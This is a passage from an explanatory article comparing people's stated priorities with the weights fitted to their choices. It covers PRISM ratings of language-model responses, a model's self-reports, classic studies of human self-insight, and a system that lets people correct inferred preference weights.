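In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the attributes into the options. With ordinary AI responses, researchers have to decide which attributes to include and how to measure them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. It analyses PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity from 0 to 100. They then held a median of six conversations, rating up to four responses to the same prompt at the start of each.

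The researchers built a text proxy for each of seven surveyed attributes. They counted numbers and capitalized words for factuality, and cautionary phrases for safety. They also measured five features that were not in the survey, including length, formatting and refusal language. The table shows some of the fitted weights, in points on the 1-to-100 rating scale per standard deviation of each feature.

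| Feature | Surveyed attribute it stands for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | 0.05 |

The five extra features explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did. A formula that used only which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation. Adding the proxies raised this to 22.6%, and adding the extra features instead raised it to 23.1%.

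These weights don't show that people care more about length than safety, because the 0.05 is the weight on caution phrases, which had almost no association with how safe participants thought a response was. The proxy for factuality had almost no association with perceived factuality either, but longer responses did seem more factual to participants. Some of the weight on length may therefore reflect information that the proxies missed.

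With the text proxies, there was no clear relationship between how important people said an attribute was and how much weight they gave it. The weight rose by an average of 0.09 points for each standard deviation of stated importance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

They then scored each response on an attribute by how well other participants thought its model performed on that attribute. With this measure, the weight rose by 0.93 points. People who prioritized creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the measure for a different attribute, the average fell to −0.06, so the result isn't just a general preference for good models. But this measure reflects how people view a model overall, not the particular response, and the 21 models' scores on different attributes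 have an average correlation of 0.92.

Participants could express a preference about length, but the survey didn't ask for one. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, while participants' relative priorities among the surveyed attributes didn't predict that weight.

People also differed in stable ways. The average weight on length was 0.23, measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings, and the standard deviation across people was 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses when the other features are equal.

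Identifying those people is much harder. Weights estimated from two random halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulated data with real differences between people gave similarly low correlations, including 0.04 for length, so a low correlation is expected with so few conversations. Personal weights also didn't improve predictions of which responses people would prefer. The most useful personal information, comments from other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points from a base of 65.8%, while a better formula for everyone raised it by 1.11 points.

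### Four explanations for the gap

A gap between stated priorities and fitted weights may mean that people or models don't know what drives their choices. The early Qwen3 model is a clear case, because its fitted weights were close to the true ones but its reports were not. The PRISM results are much weaker evidence of poor self-insight, since the same stated priorities matched the ratings once the researchers measured the attributes differently.

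Mismatched measures could therefore plausibly explain much of the PRISM gap. Someone who says they value factual answers hasn't said whether they care about capitalized words. General importance ratings also don't refer to a particular range of attribute values, and people barely adjust their ratings when they see a range.

Context could also make stated priorities differ from fitted weights, even if both are accurate on average. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics and rose with prompt length, so no single statement about length could describe every case.

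*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) looked for such effects in language models by asking each model a general question and then putting it in specific situations. The probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by 0.37 on average between the general question and the specific situations, and small changes in the situation often reversed the choice.

Some of these reversals don't require any change in priorities. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and in one of the situations the model is asked whether a car should hit two people to save five. Suppose a model counts each life saved as 1 and each death it causes as −3. Sacrificing one person scores 5 − 3 = 2 and sacrificing two scores 5 − 6 = −1, so the same weights favour the first and reject the second. In another pair, the model is asked whether people in general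 value looks over money in a partner, then asked to play a man called Peter and choose one. Peter's choice can differ from most people's without contradicting the first answer.

Finally, noise in the fitted weights can make accurate reports look inaccurate. Even if people reported their weights perfectly, the correlation between reported and fitted weights would be at most the square root of the fitted weights' reliability, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. In the PRISM simulation, the correlation of 0.04 between halves implies that the fitted length weights have a reliability of about 0.08 when all the conversations are used. Perfect reports would then correlate with the fitted weights at only about 0.29. The PRISM researchers avoided this problem in their main test by estimating one relationship across all participants, without first estimating each person's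 weights.

### People reporting their own weights

Psychologists have debated these explanations for decades. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements and often explain them with plausible theories. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, compared the two kinds of weight. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* summarizes later research as showing that people have partial self-insight, and that how much they have depends on how researchers measure it.

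A judge may not be using a weighted sum, which can make fitted weights hard to compare with stated priorities. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. Both did a substantial amount of "configural" processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. A broker who described this processing perfectly would still seem to lack self-insight if a researcher compared the description with a single weight for each factor.

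Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that studies in the 1970s and 1980s made this mistake by assuming that everyone used a weighted sum. They had people make 100 choices between homes or films, each with nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes. The researchers compared a weighted sum with six simpler rules, such as deciding on one attribute alone, and used whichever fitted each person's choices best. Only 40% of participants used the weighted sum.

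The correlations between reported and fitted weights, averaged over participants, were high:

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three highest-weighted attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. Participants also did better than outside observers, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for estimating the weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so participants must have known something that their choices alone didn't show.

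They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the rule that best fitted their choices, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. So someone who correctly says that location matters twice as much as size may still be wrong about whether a larger home can make up for a worse location.

The conditions were much more favourable than in PRISM. The reports used the same attribute names as the options, each person made 100 choices, and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The correlations were lower for films, perhaps partly because the attributes came from user ratings of real films. A film with a good plot probably tends to have good dialogue too, which would make the weights on plot and dialogue harder to separate.

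### Letting people correct the weights

If choices and reports each contain information that the other lacks, a researcher could combine them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that shows people what it has inferred from their choices and lets them correct it:

1. A language model gives reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten named attributes, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films.
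2. The language model compares options on each attribute, and the system turns its answers into scores.
3. A person makes 20 choices. After each one, the system shows what it would infer about three of the attributes, for example that the person likes emotional films.
4. The person corrects these inferences. One group could only keep or remove them, while another chose from five levels, from "skip" to "love" in the film version.
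5. The system fits ten weights to the person's choices, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards the corrections.

The named attributes were useful even without corrections. They predicted choices better than ten random combinations of the underlying text features did, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Corrections changed the accuracy further:

| | Keep or remove | Choose a level |
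|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points | +2.6 points |

The drop of 0.7 points could be chance, so corrections helped in three of the four cases and made no clear difference in the other. They helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. With ten weights and so few comparisons, many sets of weights fit the choices, and a person can rule some of them out by saying, for example, that a film's emotional depth had nothing to do with the choice. As the number of choices grew, the two versions became about equally accurate.

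In all four cases, participants preferred the summary of their preferences that included their corrections, even for films in the keep-or-remove group, where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. People's approval of a set of weights is therefore weak evidence that it describes how they choose. The summaries used a stronger penalty than most of the accuracy figures did, so the two results don't describe exactly the same weights.

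The corrected weights are also harder to interpret than either source alone. The stronger the penalty, the more they reflect what the person said rather than what the person chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the penalty strength that gave the most accurate predictions, which differed between moral dilemmas and films.
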